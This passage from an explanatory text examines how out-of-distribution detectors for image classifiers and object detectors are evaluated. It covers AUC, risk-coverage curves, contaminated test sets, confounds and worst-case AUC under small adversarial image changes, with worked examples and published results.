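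### Right and wrong answers

If two classifiers' score distributions match on ID scans and match on OOD scans, their AUCs are equal, even if one classifier diagnoses 95% of the ID scans correctly and the other only 60%.

In practice, accuracy and detection are often related, because the score usually comes from the classifier. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested many networks trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When the score was the maximum softmax probability, the more accurate networks generally missed fewer OOD images. This simple relation disappeared when each network was paired with its best detection method.

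Some training methods improve detection but lower accuracy. Outlier exposure, for example, trains a classifier to be uncertain about sample OOD images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained one CIFAR-10 network with it and one without. Outlier exposure made most kinds of unfamiliar object easier to detect, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. The AUC reflects only the improvement in detection.

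The AUC can also count a useful flag as a mistake. If a brain scan is so ambiguous that the classifier gets the diagnosis wrong, a doctor would want to be warned, but flagging the scan counts as a false alarm because it is ID. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, attribute this problem to the labels used in the evaluation. Most papers on OOD detection present their detectors as a way to catch a classifier's failures, but test whether they recover an "outlier label", which depends only on where the input came from, rather than a "failure label", which records whether the classifier's answer was wrong.

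The aims of detecting unfamiliar classes and finding unreliable labels conflict on many ImageNet inputs. Some of the photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with pictures of unfamiliar classes, scores based on the classifier's uncertainty had an AUC of only about 0.6. That is a poor result for detecting unfamiliar classes, but someone who wants to know which labels to distrust might be glad to have both kinds of image flagged.

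### The risk-coverage curve

To include correctness, suppose the system accepts the inputs with the lowest scores and refuses to answer the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and risk is now the share of accepted inputs that it answers wrongly. (With a graded loss, risk is the average loss on accepted inputs.) An accepted OOD input always counts as an error, because none of the available answers fits. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and the area under it is

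AURC = ∫ Risk(κ) dκ, with the coverage κ running from 0 to 1.

This is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

To see what the curve adds, suppose two classifiers share the nine-input detector's scores. Classifier P is wrong only on the ID input that scores 0.7, and classifier Q only on the ID input that scores 0.1. Both have an ID accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.825.

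| Highest score accepted | Coverage | Errors of P | Errors of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 0.9 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Averaged over every possible number of accepted inputs, the risk is 0.26 for P and 0.54 for Q. P is much safer because its one mistake on an ID input has a high score, so a strict threshold rejects that input.

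However, the risk-coverage curve depends on the prior π, the fraction of inputs that are OOD. At full coverage, the risk is π plus (1 − π) times the error rate on ID inputs. This risk is 5/9 here, but it would be about 0.21 if only 1% of inputs were OOD. The area under the curve therefore depends on a benchmark's arbitrary mix of ID and OOD inputs, as the AUPRC does.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve as the main measure when the goal is to prevent wrong answers, because it reflects both how often the classifier errs and how well the score finds the errors. One of their examples is ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate whether a classifier is right. In its original evaluation, ConfidNet separated right answers from wrong ones better than a baseline that averages the softmax over many runs with random parts of the network switched off.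 But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, so the baseline had fewer mistakes to find. On CIFAR-100, the baseline had the better (lower) area, 0.067 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet.

No method in their study beat softmax baselines across the whole range of failures. Methods designed for OOD detection did best when the new inputs were very unlike the training data. One such method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's internal features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the features. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it had a lower area than the maximum softmax probability when the new inputs were small photographs of other objects (0.185 versus 0.208), but a higher area when they were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images (0.016 versus 0.010).

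In tests on new classes, a detector can improve the area by finding ordinary misclassifications instead of new objects. Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving out of these tests the ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so that a detector neither gains nor loses by flagging them.

### Ranking methods by different tasks

Paplhám and colleagues measured how much the choice of task matters by ranking the same fourteen uncertainty estimation methods in several ways. One ranking used the AUC for OOD detection. Another used the area under the risk-coverage curve for selective prediction, in which the model declines to answer some inputs. They rescaled this area so that the best possible order of inputs gets 0 and a random order gets 1, which removes much of the effect of accuracy. A third ranking used regret, the part of a model's expected loss that a perfect predictor would have avoided.

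For example, suppose 70% of people label a blurry picture "dog" and 30% label it "cat". A model that answers "cat" will disagree with a random person 70% of the time. Even the best answer, "dog", will disagree 30% of the time, so the model's regret is the difference, 40 percentage points. Calculating regret requires knowing how people's labels vary, so the study used datasets such as CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image.

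On CIFAR-10H, the rankings of fourteen methods by regret and by OOD detection were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation was 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Random variation in training doesn't explain this, because two training runs ranked the methods by regret in nearly the same order (0.93). But fourteen methods are too few to estimate a correlation of 0.18 precisely, and the two rankings agreed more elsewhere, reaching a correlation of 0.64 on a dataset of faces labelled with apparent ages.

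The rankings by selective prediction and by regret agreed on most of the datasets, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H, because the inputs with the highest total risk also tended to have the highest regret. On one dataset of tree species, the correlation was 0.98 for networks trained on one label per image but only 0.25 for networks trained on the full spread of human labels, which left less avoidable error. A fourth ranking used active learning, in which a model chooses the inputs that people should label next. It correlated little with the ranking by regret, at 0.18 on CIFAR-10H and −0.08 on the faces.

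A thought experiment by Li and colleagues helps explain why OOD detection differs. Training a classifier of cats and dogs on unlimited ID data would remove the uncertainty about its parameters that comes from lack of data, but aeroplanes would still belong to neither class. A good estimate of that uncertainty therefore need not help detect aeroplanes.

### Separating distributions as a goal

One could reply that separating two distributions is a legitimate task in itself. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for anomaly detection when there is no classifier whose mistakes could be counted. Even with a classifier, the reason an input was flagged can matter. A stroke scan in the Alzheimer's clinic should go to a stroke specialist, while an ambiguous scan of the usual kind needs a second reading. A score that counts both as classifier failures would not show whether the detector can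 find the strokes.

The criticism by Li and colleagues is compatible with this reply, because they object to the methods and not to the task. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect dogs from its internal features. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537. The classifier had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, although dogs are plainly a different kind of animal. The AUC correctly showed that the detector barely worked.

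They also gave a linear classifier the features of both ID and OOD images, to see how well any method could do with those features. On a difficult ImageNet test, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUC, even with the largest network. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the features better. But no choice of threshold would recover information the features lack.

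The reply holds only for claims about telling in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones. A paper that claims to reduce wrong diagnoses needs to report how many remain after the detector removes the scans it flags.

### Averages over several OOD datasets

Suppose a detector has AUCs of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70 on three OOD datasets. The mean, 0.89, is far from all three and doesn't show that the detector failed on the last. Pooling the datasets against the same ID images gives a mean weighted by dataset size, since the AUC of a fixed score is linear in the OOD distribution. If the first two datasets have 10,000 images each and the last has 1,000, the pooled AUC is 0.97.

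*OOD-RL-Bench*, a recent benchmark, tests eight detectors by introducing one of nine faults while a trained program lands a simulated spacecraft. The detector with the second-highest mean AUC, 0.839, uses statistics of the latest readings, such as their average and slope. Its AUC was 0.999 for noisy sensors but 0.533 for delayed readings and 0.489 for a fault that appeared only when the main engine fired. A user who saw only the mean wouldn't know that the detector performed close to chance on two of the nine faults. The detector with the highest mean, 0.874, did better on these two, but its AUCs were only 0.697 and 0.636.

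The designer of a benchmark also chooses how strong each shift is. One of the faults exaggerates every change in the spacecraft's position and motion. The best detector's AUC was 0.608 when the fault made these changes 15% larger, and 0.927 when it made them 120% larger. A single AUC for "altered dynamics" would depend mostly on which strength the benchmark used.

Averages over image classes can also hide failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes that are absent from ImageNet's 1,000, and measured FPR95 in its usual form. The detector with the best average combined the Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer network. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often taking them for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A detector that used the same distance with another network accepted every plain black, white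 or grey test image, the kind a broken camera might produce.

For this reason they recommend publishing the result for every class as well as the mean. Readers can then look up the inputs that matter for their use and check whether a new method improves on most classes or only a few. The ranking of methods may well be more stable than the values. On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.92 between how well methods detect similar OOD images and how well they detect very different ones. But the best of fourteen methods may still miss most of the difficult inputs, so a user needs to know how well the chosen method works.

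### ID images in OOD test sets

The formula for mixtures also shows what happens when some "OOD" test images are really ID. Let a share ε of them be random draws from D_I. Such an image is as likely to score above an ID test image as below it, so comparing the two gives an AUC of ½. Hence

measured AUC = (1 − ε)·AUC + ε/2.

Even a perfect detector can't exceed 1 − ε/2. Differences between detectors shrink by a factor of 1 − ε.

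Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet and found that many showed an object from one of ImageNet's classes. The table gives the share of such images in seven datasets and what the formula would imply for two detectors, one perfect and one with a true AUC of 0.95.

| OOD dataset | Images with ID objects | Measured AUC if the true AUC is 1 | Measured AUC if the true AUC is 0.95 |
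|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Some of these mistakes are visible from the labels alone. Places, for instance, includes hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others are visible only in the images themselves, such as a table knife photographed next to a plate.

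The last two columns are only a guide, because these images aren't random draws from ImageNet. A better classifier can get a worse result when the ID object is small or in the background. One test image showed a flying fox in front of some oranges. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, an ImageNet class, with high confidence, so the evaluation counted an error against it. An older network misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it was credited with flagging the image. Images like this can reverse the order of detectors, whereas random draws from D_I would only compress the differences between them.

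When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images and measured again, the vision transformer's FPR95 on Species fell by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6% with the maximum softmax probability. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector had appeared to miss contained ID objects.

Contamination may also weaken part of the case against current methods. Li and colleagues report that every uncertainty-based method they tried was close to chance on the "striped" images in Textures, and take this as evidence that classifiers can be confident about OOD inputs. But *In or Out?* notes that the stripes in these images often belong to zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so a classifier that confidently recognises one hasn't made a mistake.

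NINCO avoids the problem because every image was inspected and the doubtful ones were discarded. It was released with 2,715 clean images from eleven older test sets. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) later made a similar correction in *FindMeIfYouCan* for object detection, where a model has to find and label each object in a picture. They found people and dining tables in the standard OOD sets for models trained to recognise both. They removed the labelled cases automatically, then checked the remaining images by hand.

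### Differences that have nothing to do with novelty

Even when every label is right, the ID and OOD samples can differ in an irrelevant way that affects the detector's scores. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, each fault begins a third of the way through the flight. A score may rise after that moment even without a fault, because a normal landing looks different from the start of a descent. The obvious test, which compares the scores before and after that moment, would not separate this rise from the effect of the fault.

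This badly distorted the results of one detector, which measures how quickly the spacecraft's path diverges from similar paths in the reference data. Its average AUC on the obvious test was 0.901, but even on flights with no fault, its late scores could be told from its early ones with an AUC of 0.812. The benchmark therefore compares the scores from a faulty flight with those from a fault-free flight at the same time steps. With this comparison, the detector's AUC fell to 0.539, while the best detector's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

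The benchmark also reports a cruder correction, which subtracts the AUC on fault-free flights from the original AUC and adds 0.5. For the path-divergence detector, the averages give 0.901 − 0.812 + 0.5 = 0.589. This is close to the matched result but not equal to it, because AUCs aren't additive when a score responds to both time and faults.

The same problem can arise in medicine. Suppose all the stroke scans in a test set come from a second hospital, whose scanner produces brighter images. A score based on brightness alone would have a high AUC. A researcher could check for this by collecting healthy scans from the second hospital and calculating the AUC between them and the original ID scans. If it is well above 0.5, the detector is responding at least partly to the scanner. That is a fault only if the hospital doesn't want to count a change of scanner as OOD, but either way the high AUC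 on the stroke scans isn't evidence that the detector can recognise a stroke.

### Objects that are never scored

In object detection, the AUC covers only the objects that the model finds. The model proposes boxes that might contain an object and discards those below a confidence threshold. The OOD detector then scores the remaining boxes. If the model draws no box around an animal on the road, the animal has no score and can't lower the AUC.

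Suppose there are 100 unknown objects, and the model draws boxes around 40 of them. If the OOD detector flags 36 of those 40, the evaluation gives a TPR of 90%, but the system has flagged only 36% of the unknown objects. Similarly, an AUC of 0.95 on the 40 boxes would become 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 if the evaluation included the 60 objects that the system can't flag at any threshold.

Montoya and colleagues found that gaps of this size occur in practice. A model trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images in one OOD set, so published AUCs for that model were based on only about 40% of the images. The boxes that are scored may also miss the OOD objects. In one image, the model overlooked some camels and mistakenly reported a car. The standard evaluation would count flagging the "car" as a success, even though the camels went undetected.

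Their benchmark sorts unknown objects by how much they resemble the training classes. Leopards and laptops, for instance, are "near" for a model trained on cats and televisions. Across families of detection methods, the AUC showed no consistent trend between the near, far and farther sets, but the share of unknown objects correctly found and flagged consistently fell. It dropped from about 14% for near objects to about 3% in the farther sets for methods that use the classifier's outputs, alone or combined with its features, and to about 9% for methods that use internal features alone.

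In image classification, near OOD inputs are usually the harder ones. Here the model was more likely to detect them, because they resembled known classes, but also more likely to give them a familiar label. It missed most of the very different objects. These percentages also have limits, because they depend on the confidence threshold for boxes and on complete labelling of the test images. If a detector correctly flags an unknown object that nobody labelled, the detection does not count as correct. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kinds of measure.

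### Worst-case AUC

An ordinary test set contains each OOD image exactly as someone photographed it. An attacker, however, might alter the image slightly to get it past the detector. The worst-case AUC assumes that the attacker changes every OOD image in the most damaging way allowed. With X_I and X_O as random ID and OOD images,

worst-case AUC = P( min s(z) > s(X_I) ), where the minimum is over all images z within δ of X_O.

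"Within δ" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than δ. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) sets δ to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that is hardly visible. The ID images stay unchanged, and the minimum applies to each OOD image separately. If the attacker could instead replace every OOD image with the single most deceptive one in the dataset, nearly every detector would have an AUC close to 0.

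Nobody can search all the permitted changes to an image, so researchers calculate two limits on the worst-case AUC instead. The first is the AUC when the detector is under attack. The worst-case AUC can be no higher than this, but a weak attack can leave the limit far above it. Meinke and colleagues used stronger attacks on two earlier defences and found them much less robust than their inventors had claimed.

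The other limit is a guarantee, like the one described earlier for the 2020 detectors of Bitterwolf and colleagues. The calculation starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel could take and works out the corresponding range for every number in the network, layer by layer. For example, the highest possible value of a weighted sum uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. The final range may be wider than necessary, but no permitted change can produce a score outside it.

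A detector with a high AUC on unaltered images can still fail under such changes. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier separated CIFAR-10 test images from pictures of house numbers with an AUC of 93.8%. After an attack altered the house numbers, the AUC fell to 0.3%, meaning that the classifier almost always scored an altered house number as more ID than a real ID image.

Meinke and colleagues addressed this by adding a small second network that estimates the probability q that an image is ID. The combined system takes a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities, with weight q, and equal probabilities for all K classes, with weight 1 − q, so its confidence can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. If q is guaranteed to stay below 0.3 for an OOD image, then with ten classes the confidence stays below 0.37, even if an attack has misled the classifier. The system had an ordinary AUC of 98.3% on the house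 numbers and a worst-case AUC between 53.3% and 54.1%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, against 95.01% for the standard classifier.

Earlier guarantees had greater drawbacks. Bitterwolf and colleagues built theirs into the classifier. Enforcing it for every OOD training image also lowered the network's confidence on many ID images, so they also tried enforcing it for only the easiest 80%. Meinke and colleagues retrained both versions and tested them on pictures of classrooms. The stricter version had a guaranteed AUC of 74.6% and an ordinary AUC of 84.9%, while the relaxed version had 70.6% and 97.4%. Both had a CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 87%.

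A guaranteed 53.3% is much better than 0.3% but still modest, since a detector that gave every image the same score would get 50% if ties counted half, and no attack could change its scores. The guarantee also applies to the ranking of inputs, not to any particular threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, neither their system nor any other had a useful guarantee on the share of altered OOD images that would be accepted.
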